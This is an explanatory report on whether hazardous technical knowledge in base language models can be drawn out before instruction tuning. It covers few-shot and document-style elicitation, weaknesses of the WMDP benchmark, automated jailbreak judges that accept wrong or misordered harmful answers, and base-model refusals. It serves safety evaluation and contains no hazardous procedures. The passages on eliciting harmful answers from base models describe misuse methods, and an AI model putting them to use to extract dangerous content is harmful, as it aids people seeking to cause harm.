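# Whether dangerous knowledge in base language models is accessible before instruction tuning

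## What a base model is and what access to its knowledge means

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, before any training to act as an assistant. It learns from trillions of words of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and some of this text covers dangerous subjects such as pathogens, toxic chemicals and breaking into computers. Further training turns base models into the chatbots most people use, teaching them to answer questions and refuse some requests. Several developers also publish the base model for anyone to download. Researchers have difficulty testing how hard it would be to get hazardous technical knowledge out of a base model, because a model that gives no answer may still hold the information.

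### From text prediction to an assistant

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It does this by minimizing the loss, which for a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … is the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The loss doesn't measure truth or helpfulness, but facts get into the weights because they help prediction. For example, the loss on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is lower if the model gives "Canberra" a high probability.

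Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining came first and was by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage then trained the model to handle long documents. The result of these stages was Olmo 3 Base. The term "midtraining" is recent, and according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition and defined it as an intermediate phase, smaller than pretraining, that mixes specialized data with general text.

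Instruction tuning trains the base model to respond to requests, using examples that pair requests with good responses. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes the aim as getting the model to answer when the prompt is a question, summarize when asked for a summary, and give a list when asked for a recipe. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but special markers separate the user's words from the reply, and usually only the reply's tokens count towards the loss.

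Preference training comes next in most pipelines. Each example pairs a request with a preferred and a rejected response, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A program might, for instance, reward responses whose final number is correct. Post-training is the common name for instruction tuning and all later steps. Developers can skip steps, and one Olmo 3 variant went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

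### Why a base model may leave a question unanswered

A base model continues text rather than answering questions as an assistant would. If someone types only "What is the capital of Australia?", the most likely continuation depends on where such a line tends to appear. On a quiz sheet, the next line is another question. In a forum thread, the first reply often quotes the question. On a travel site, the line may be a heading above a paragraph about flights. "Canberra" is one of several plausible continuations, so a grader looking for that word would often mark the model wrong.

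OpenAI published a well-known example of this in 2022, reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, produced similar requests about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, explained that people went to the Moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

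Base models vary widely in how often they answer a question rather than just continue the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each output was an attempt to answer, whatever its quality, or a continuation of the question. When given only the question, with no template around it, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template.

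The same experiments show how badly a score can understate a model's ability. With identical weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks when given bare questions, 23.8% when given four worked examples first, and 0.0% when given a template borrowed from a different model. Someone who had tried only that template would have concluded that the model could do no mathematics.

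Even a clear wrong answer is ambiguous. In *Position*, a paper on testing base models for reasoning, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) pointed out that good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, and they found examples in a real pretraining collection, including a worked "common mistake" in supply-and-demand analysis. A base model that reproduces such text may give an incorrect option and then explain why it is incorrect. They concluded that researchers cannot simply treat a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer. I would put less weight on this where the prompt contains a run of correct answers, since the likeliest continuation is then another correct one. But researchers can infer little about what the weights hold from a low score on a bare question, and such a score is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

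### Three ways to prompt a base model

In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples before the new case so that the model continues the pattern. A user might write "France: Paris", then "Japan: Tokyo", then "Australia:". The examples show the model both the task and the answer format. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that base models given five examples were much better than chat models at giving only the answer.

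A completion prompt is an unfinished text whose natural continuation contains the answer, such as "The capital of Australia is". Because it contains no question, the model won't continue with more questions.

Document-style framing means writing the prompt as the start of a document that would normally contain the wanted information. To get the capital of Australia, for example, the prompt could be the opening of an encyclopedia entry on the country's government. The type of document can also affect the expected quality of the continuation, since a model is likely to continue a reference work differently from a comment thread.

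All three leave the model's weights unchanged. They are forms of elicitation, which means any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

### Stored, accessible and usable knowledge

Knowledge is stored if it is in the weights, accessible if a person can obtain it with modest effort, and usable if the output is accurate and complete enough to act on. In practice, knowledge can meet some of these conditions but not others.

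Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between storage and access in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the source article up to just before the fact, then either let it continue the text or asked it a direct question. A fact counted as "encoded", their word for stored, if more than half of the gradable responses were correct on at least one of these two tasks. It counted as "known" if it met the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two of which asked in the reverse direction. In their example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

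The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Most of the models were finished chat products, so instruction tuning does not remove the gap between storing a fact and recalling it.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. One definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations independently, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples, but it never gave that answer in another 20 attempts without the letter. Across the English words that the six models had failed to produce, giving the correct first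 letter raised success by 50 percentage points over a plain retry. Xia and colleagues could not rule out that the letter merely narrows a search among fitting words, which makes the result weaker evidence of retrieval.

Both experiments give the model information that an ordinary questioner may not have. Someone who doesn't know the word won't know its first letter, and someone looking for a fact rarely has the hundred words that precede it in the source. Effort therefore includes both the work of prompting and the knowledge needed to prompt well. If the prompt must contain most of the answer, the model has stored the information, but the people who need it can hardly access it.

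A model that can state individual facts correctly may still give unusable instructions. For example, it may correctly complete separate sentences stating that the A above middle C sounds at 440 hertz, that most piano notes have three strings, and that a tuner sets each fifth about a fiftieth of a semitone narrower than pure. The same model may then write fluent tuning instructions that leave out muting two of the three strings. A beginner who follows them hears all three strings at once, cannot tell which is out of tune, and makes the piano worse.

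*StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of procedural understanding, counts an omission like this as a critical failure, which is an error that prevents completion of the task or makes the instructions unusable. A plan is valid only if it has no critical failures. *How2Everything* (2026) also tests whole procedures, using 7,000 reserved from the 351,000 it collected from the web. Scores rose with both model size and training stage. Tests of single facts would miss part of that difference. WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, has the same limit. It tests proxy knowledge, which is expert knowledge related to a hazard but safe to publish.

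### How much effort, and what tuning adds

Two questions about base models follow. The first is how much effort it takes to make stored knowledge accessible and then usable. The second is whether instruction tuning adds ability or mainly draws out what the model learned in pretraining.

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the tuning process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to elicit by prompting alone. It argued that the tuning left little room for new capabilities because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical formulation of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a general form of this surfacing view.

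The argument from scale is weaker now, because post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of compute, though. Surfacing can also matter a great deal to users. OpenAI's evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a significant margin, even when GPT-3's prompts began with an introduction meant to make it follow instructions.

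Both questions matter more once a developer publishes the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can review applications, filter outputs and watch for misuse, all of which OpenAI said it did in 2022. It can also withhold the base model and offer only a version trained to refuse. Once the weights are published, the company no longer controls how people use the model. Users can choose any prompt, draw as many samples as their hardware allows, and do the instruction tuning themselves.

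Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a recent base model with about 398 billion parameters, released under a licence that permits free use and modification. The company states that the model received no instruction data and no safety alignment. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 78% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 81% on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. A few-shot prompt could therefore draw out a good deal of ordinary knowledge before any instruction tuning. These scores don't show whether the same is true of specialist technical knowledge, let alone whole procedures. Hardware also limits access, because a model of this size does not run on an ordinary laptop.

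If tuning mostly brings out knowledge the base model already has, refusal training on the chat version gives little protection when the base version can also be downloaded. But if tuning adds a lot, tests of the base model alone will understate what a determined user could do by tuning it.

### The blurred line between base and tuned models

Arcee AI made TrueBase because base models trained without instruction data have become uncommon. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most releases with "base" in the name were trained on some instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base is the more fully trained model from the same run as TrueBase, after 17 trillion tokens. The dataset for that run included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so a model trained without instruction data was not necessarily trained only on human writing.

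About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens were instruction data, about 8% were thinking traces (worked reasoning written by other models), and roughly another 14% were synthetic questions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues compared an intermediate version of the midtraining mix with and without the instruction data and traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. Including them raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Part of what looks like raw pretrained ability in such a model therefore comes from material designed to prepare it for post-training.

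Other developers go further. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA midtraining mix in which more than a million transcripts of AI agents at work, written in the company's own chat format, made up a tenth of the data. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports pretraining small models on synthetic instruction-and-answer pairs, with about 300 billion tokens in the larger experiment.

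Some of the exposure is accidental, because web pages now contain a lot of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' text. Such training may be one reason some base models produce refusals.

A base model can handle a chat prompt badly even after seeing plenty of instruction data, so a quick trial will not reveal how much it has seen. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompt contained the special markers of the chat format. This might suggest an untouched base model, but instruction data does not always include those markers. The Olmo 3 team deliberately removed them from its instruction data. In a trial that kept them, the model emitted the markers in its answers,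 and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0 because the grading software could no longer read the results.

Where an ability came from matters little when judging the risk of a published model, since the model can do the same things either way. It matters much more when comparing models to see what instruction tuning adds. If Olmo 3 Base and its instruction-tuned version score alike on a test, one reason may be that the base model was also trained on instructions.

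## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge in language models with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge introduced above. It suits base models because they don't have to hold a conversation to take it. But it is easy to overestimate a model's knowledge from its score, because a model can guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions and choices, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one.

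### What WMDP contains

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) offered the test as a public alternative to the private evaluations that AI companies and governments were developing. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and more than a dozen universities and other companies. Writing the questions cost over $200,000. Each question has one correct answer among four options. The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, a total of 3,668, as in the conference paper.

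The question writers were academics and technical consultants in the three fields. They first set out how a person might misuse a model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that such a person might need to answer. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. In the first release, about two thirds of the cybersecurity questions concerned finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and many of those required the model to interpret program code or network data. The cybersecurity part therefore tests some reasoning as well as memory. The biology part is closer to a test of facts, many of them from published papers.

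### Why the questions are proxies

A public test of directly dangerous knowledge would spread it, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels and built WMDP from the middle one. They left out general knowledge, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, because it was too ordinary to test, and directly dangerous knowledge because it was too sensitive to publish. WMDP's questions cover facts that are precursors to the dangerous ones, components of them, or closely related to them.

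If piano tuning were the dangerous subject and nobody could publish questions about it, a test might instead ask about a precursor (what causes the slow throbbing between two nearly equal pitches), a neighbour (how to tune a harpsichord) or a component (how many strings a piano note has). Someone who could answer all three would probably know more about piano tuning than someone who could answer none, but might never have tuned a piano.

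To keep sensitive material out, Li and colleagues dropped any question an expert flagged. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

Because of this caution, some questions test ordinary specialist knowledge, so a model can earn part of its score with what any good graduate student in the field would know. The first release had 4,157 questions. Of its 412 chemistry questions, 130 were labelled "general knowledge", and of its 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 295 were labelled "background knowledge". It also had 1,520 biology questions, 247 more than the current version. According to a project notice copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the team removed some of them in April 2024 for "insufficient dual-use potential", after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI raised the issue.

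Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones. They tested two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on the public questions and on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Each model answered both sets before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both times.

This gives limited support for using the public questions as a stand-in for more dangerous ones. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction. Both sets were written through the same process, so they may share clues that give away the answers. The check also covered only biology and only tuned models. At most, it shows that a model that does well on the public questions also does well on multiple-choice questions about more dangerous facts.

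### Scoring a model that does not converse

Evaluation software usually builds a prompt from a line naming the subject, the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The natural next token is a letter, so this is a kind of completion prompt. The model doesn't have to write an answer, because the software compares the probabilities it gives to the four letters and counts the most probable one as its choice.

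Cloze scoring leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The software gives the model the question and "Answer:", then separately measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each of the four options as a continuation.

The table works through both methods for the question "Why do many leaves turn yellow in autumn?", with invented probabilities.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the option | Probability of the whole text | Typical probability per token |
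|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. They freeze. | 0.08 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| B. The green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow ones. | 0.41 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| C. They collect pollen. | 0.03 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| D. They dry out in the wind. | 0.12 | 7 | 0.00001 | 0.19 |

Letter scoring picks B, which is correct. The probabilities of the four letters add up to only 0.64, because the model gives the other 0.36 to continuations such as a blank line or the start of a sentence. This doesn't affect the result, since B would win even if the letters had a combined probability of 0.01, as long as it was the most probable of the four. The method therefore works on a base model that would rarely answer the question if left to continue freely. It also gives a tuned model no opportunity to refuse. But a model that only slightly prefers B gets the same score as one that is nearly certain.

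Cloze scoring needs a correction for length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token added. In the example, the model gives each of the ten tokens in option B a probability of 0.5, and the product is about 0.001. "They freeze" has a probability of 0.01, so without a correction it would score higher because it is shorter. The correction divides the log probability by the number of tokens, so an option a with n tokens scores (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁). The last column shows this score converted back to a probability, and B scores much higher.

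The correction is imperfect because some tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them (such as "down" after "breaks"), so a long option made of stock phrases can get a misleadingly high average. A model may also know why leaves turn yellow but expect the answer to begin with "Chlorophyll", and so give the test's phrasing a low probability. Cloze scores can therefore understate knowledge, while letter scores can overstate it because the model sees all the options and can compare them.

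### Shortcuts in the questions

Option B in the example is also the longest, so a person who knew nothing about leaves might choose it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing.

They then gave three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. The Llama 3.3 result is the most informative because that model is unlikely to have memorized the test. Its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. There were 405 questions that all three models got right. If their successes had been unrelated, there would have been about 180, so some questions are evidently much easier to guess than others.

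O'Brien and colleagues built two repaired subsets of the biology part:

- The robust subset drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. It uses ordinary letter scoring, and it controls for answers that a model can guess from the options alone.
- The cloze subset has 1,076 questions and uses length-corrected cloze scoring, so the model can't compare the options at all. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

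The repairs lower scores considerably. O'Brien and colleagues trained a base model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered data, and it scored 52.8% on the full biology part, only seven points better than always choosing the longest answer. It scored 43.2% on the robust subset and 36.3% on the cloze subset. If the model knew some answers and guessed evenly among the four options for the rest, it knew about 37%, 24% and 15% of the answers, respectively.

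Only part of that drop comes from removing guesswork. A model that sees only the options may pick the right one because it recognizes a true statement. Option B, for example, describes something that really happens to leaves, while "They collect pollen" explains very little. Removing such questions therefore also removes some that test real knowledge, and probably leaves a harder test. Even so, something besides knowledge of the subject clearly helps models answer the 405 questions, since a version of the model trained without most of the relevant biology still answered 49% of them correctly.

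### Base and tuned versions of the same model

To see what instruction tuning adds, researchers need scores for a base model and its tuned version on the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues published these scores for two models, OLMo-2 7B and Gemma-3 4B, while comparing their own model with others. The scores below are percentages on the biology part.

| Model | Version | All 1,273 questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
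|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | Base | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Base | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | Tuned | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Base | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | Tuned | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tuned | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Tuned | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |

Instruction tuning changed every score by less than three points. On the full test, it slightly lowered OLMo's score and raised Gemma's. The tuned Gemma answered 36 more questions correctly than the base version, but 25 of those came from the 405 that models can guess without reading the question. Tuning seems to have improved Gemma's test-taking more than its knowledge of biology.

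Both tuned versions did better on the cloze subset, by 26 questions for OLMo and 21 for Gemma. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points. Comparing two versions of one model is somewhat more precise because they tend to miss the same questions, but gains of about two points could still be noise.

The last two rows show Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu-3 8B, two different tunings of the same base model. Llama scores about three points higher on the full test, while Tulu scores about three and a half points higher on the cloze subset. So the choice of tuning recipe can matter as much as whether the model has had instruction tuning.

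O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their base model was losing points because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained it further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU, after removing any that might teach research biology. This practice with the format raised its score on the robust subset slightly, from 43.6% to 45.6%. On the same subset, full instruction tuning raised Gemma's score by about one point and lowered OLMo's by about two.

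However, this base model was already familiar with such questions. Instruction-style data made up about a fifth of its final training stage, and O'Brien and colleagues included it partly to introduce the model to the kind of task it would face. A base model without this exposure might gain more from practice.

The evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of small models, tested only on biology. It suggests that a base model can already recognize nearly all the facts that its tuned version can, so a tester who has only the base model could use its WMDP score as a fairly close estimate of the score after tuning.

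### Recent scores

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and understanding code with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Meta tested only tuned models. Code World Model scored 78.1% on biology, 64.6% on chemistry and 63.6% on cybersecurity. The other three scored 83–86% on biology, 66–77% on chemistry and 61–71% on cybersecurity.

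Meta had the models write out their answers, with up to 65,536 tokens for each response, and used another model to extract the chosen option when the format was wrong. Only gpt-oss-120b refused any of the biology or chemistry questions. It refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes only the chemistry part. Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, scored 62.4%. Scores in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 the highest. In describing this test, Reflection AI does not say whether it scored the base or the tuned version, but the test is part of its safety assessment of the finished model.

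Beam's 62.4% and Code World Model's 64.6% are not directly comparable because the two developers measured different things. Reflection AI used letter scoring, which required Beam to answer straight after "Answer:", without any reasoning. This may put a model trained to reason at a disadvantage. Meta's method allows reasoning but also allows refusals and badly formatted answers. A fair comparison between a base and a tuned model would have to use the same method for both, and letter scoring is easier to apply to a base model.

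In older tables, "Base" can mean a model before any attempt to erase its hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used the label this way in 2024 when they listed biology scores of 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, 76.3% for Yi-34B and 81.6% for GPT-4. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B were chat models, so none of these figures shows what a model knew before instruction tuning.

The test has also become less reliable since its questions were made public in March 2024, because a model that has seen them in training can score well by remembering the answers. Several open models now score higher in biology than GPT-4 did in 2024, though on a slightly different set of questions. Some of that rise may come from exposure to the test, but published scores alone can't show how much.

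### From recognizing an answer to using it

A four-option question includes the correct answer in the prompt, so the model needs only two bits of information to pick it out. A person seeking the same fact usually has no list to choose from. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the knowledge, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is accessible. Cloze scoring is closer to unprompted recall, but the model still only rates options that the software has already worded.

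Li and colleagues made a similar distinction. In their view, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the necessary sequence of steps. A base model's low score supports the first conclusion only if researchers have ruled out difficulty with the test format, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their extra training.

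Harder question formats show how much the list of options helps. In several SecureBio tests, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the model selects every true statement and no false one. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP biology but 23.8% on one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, for which Meta reports a human expert score of 22%. Its questions are also harder and more practical, so the format explains only part of the gap.

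On Meta's own biology test, Code World Model scored 69.5% on questions with one correct answer and 28.7% on questions with several. All three comparison models also scored at least 30 points lower on questions with several correct answers.

Newer models do better on the hard format. Reflection AI reports that Beam scored 52% on a later version of the virology test, compared with 21.1% for experts. Beam also scored 61% on a test about work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 models, but was among the lower-scoring models on WMDP chemistry. A model's score on one part of WMDP is a poor guide to its knowledge of another field.

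Meta also tested whether the four models could apply their cybersecurity knowledge, giving them 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions and ten attempts at each. The models ranked in nearly the reverse of their order on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score, 70.5%, but solved the fewest puzzles, seven. The model that solved the most, gpt-oss-120b, solved eleven and had the lowest WMDP score, 61.4%. The differences are small, and four models are too few to establish a general rule, but in this group the model with the highest WMDP score was not the most capable hacker.

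None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines either, even with detailed information about the target and help whenever they got stuck. This result reflects the models of the time more than a fixed limit. In Reflection AI's later tests on a different set of 50 hacking challenges, the two best models solved 31.

Producing a result in biology also takes laboratory work. Some WMDP questions touch on practical skill by asking about troubleshooting, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment is very different from running one. Reflection AI tested an intermediate step, planning, by giving 20 people without a scientific education five hours and a chat model, either Beam or Kimi K3, to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a score of zero. These included eight of the ten written with Kimi K3, which had scored 77% on WMDP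 chemistry. The trial was small, and some of the failures may have come from refusals or from novices not knowing what to ask.

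## Written answers and refusals from base models

Written answers test more than WMDP does because the model must supply the facts itself and put any steps in a workable order, but they are much harder to grade. Base models also refuse some requests outright, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

### Why a good-looking answer can be wrong

Suppose someone asks how to make pineapple jelly, the gelatine dessert. "Gelatine comes from collagen" is accurate but irrelevant. "Set some pineapple in gelatine" is relevant and accurate but has too little detail to follow. A longer answer might read: "Dissolve 12 grams of gelatine in half a litre of warm water, stir in 200 grams of fresh pineapple and chill for four hours." This is relevant, detailed and fluent, but the jelly will never set because an enzyme in fresh pineapple breaks down gelatine. An answer with more depth would explain this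 and recommend tinned pineapple, in which heat has destroyed the enzyme.

A grader who has never made jelly would probably give the longer answer the highest mark. In specialist subjects, few people can spot such a mistake, and researchers usually leave the grading to another language model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers a harmless example from law, in which three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part. In their written work, factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%. The examiners said some of the documents could look professionally drafted to non-experts. When another language model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

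### GPT-4's ratings of base models

In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 rated the answers prompted base models gave to harmful requests about as risky as those from models fine-tuned for misuse. If the same held for hazardous technical knowledge, instruction tuning would add little to what a malicious user could already get from a base model.

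The 240 questions were split evenly among eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm. Malware is the only plainly technical category. Hate speech needs no specialist knowledge, and a coherent account of a fraud needs little. Good results in these categories are little evidence of how a model would perform on subjects where one wrong step ruins the outcome.

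The scoring could also rate a refusal as riskier than a clumsy attempt to comply, because a polite refusal contains few false statements and can earn nearly full marks for accuracy. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail, and the risk score was the average of the five ratings. One set of answers from LLaMA2-70B scored only 1.22 for relevance, which means that most of them were off topic or refused the request. The same answers scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, and their risk score was 3.29. Another set from the same model was far more relevant, at 3.55, but had a lower risk score of 3.13.

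The highest-rated answers do not have this problem, since their relevance scores were all above 4.2. They are good evidence that the base models of 2023 could write fluent and relevant replies to harmful requests. People approved 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, but the paper does not report that experts checked whether the answers were technically correct.

### What automated judges miss

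Later experiments show that this gap matters. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models responded to harmful requests with deliberately wrong information, meant to sound harmful but be useless. Five automated judges still counted between 57% and 96% of them as successes. Wu and colleagues did not check that every answer was wrong, so the judges' true error rates may be somewhat lower.

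StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had the 96% rate. Under its rubric, which *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reprints, the judge scores whether the model refused, how convincing the response was and how specific it was, and chooses the higher score when in doubt. The judge has to mention errors in its comments, but none of the three scores measures accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether judges detect steps in the wrong order, using 137 everyday how-to guides. They reordered each guide so that at least one step came before a step it depended on. StrongREJECT had accepted 136 of the originals, and its verdict changed for only two. A simpler AI judge changed 72% of its positive verdicts, but it also changed 27% when the new order was just as good as the old one.

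Wu and colleagues developed a method that checks each step against web sources. When they applied it to four existing benchmarks, it rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled answers previously counted as successes on three of them. The method also accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers, so it probably still misses many errors.

A judge given an answer key may still not grade by it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often relied on their own beliefs when these conflicted with the reference answer. The experiment deliberately swapped in incorrect reference answers, and judges might do better with correct ones. But the judge's own knowledge may be wrong on hazardous subjects.

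A human grader without the right expertise has much the same difficulty. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses from two chat models and had one person label them all. The evaluators disagreed on 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 that the person had labelled as harmful successes. Under the person's written guideline, a set of steps for weapons or hacking counted as a success even if it would not work. Wan and colleagues also warned that an annotator facing an unfamiliar subject "may accept a fabricated claim as plausible."

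### Grading by experts

In Jin, Zhang and colleagues' *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety graded harmful answers from commercial chat models more harshly than an AI judge did. The judge's scores were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. It ranked the answers in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Jin and colleagues used it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

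No public study appears to have had experts grade a base model's technical answers on a hazardous subject. The closest work concerns tuned models. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote long-form biology questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers, and the company compared its marks with those of one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric. Reflection AI's expert, who scored most of the novices' plans zero, was also grading work done with chat models.

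Without such a study, nobody outside the developers can say how often a base model's technical answer is accurate and complete enough to act on. The AI judges' scores can't simply be lowered by 18 points, because instruction tuning changes an answer's style as well as its content, and a judge that favors confident, well-organized prose may overrate tuned models more than base models. The difference between their scores would then exaggerate what tuning adds. It could also understate what tuning adds, if tuning corrected mistakes that the judge missed.

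Experts could also measure how easily a layperson would spot the errors. A base model can give many answers to the same question, and a good one is of limited use to someone who cannot tell it from the bad ones.

### Refusals before refusal training

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although researchers used to assume that models learned to do this only in post-training. In September 2024, a group of interpretability researchers tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, formatted as a user speaking to an assistant, and counted the replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

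The researchers called some of LLaMA 1's replies "incompetent refusals", meaning replies that the model doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. The reply to a request for a bread recipe, for example, might be "Sorry, I don't know how to bake." Chat models more often refuse with a long moral explanation.

When a base model says it is unable to help, that is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. People on the internet often reply that they can't help, so the model might write the same sentence whether or not it has learned, for example, a good bread recipe. The reply isn't a sign of caution either, but researchers who count refusals by their opening phrases can mistake it for a refusal on principle.

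A model can also appear cautious because it is unable to answer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. An AI judge counted every reply as a refusal, but it also rated 96% of them as low-quality text. The model did badly on harmless requests too, with a helpfulness score of 0.256 out of 1. Lemofouet and colleagues concluded that it appeared safe mainly because its Hausa was weak. They call it their "base" model because they trained it further, but it had already been instruction-tuned.

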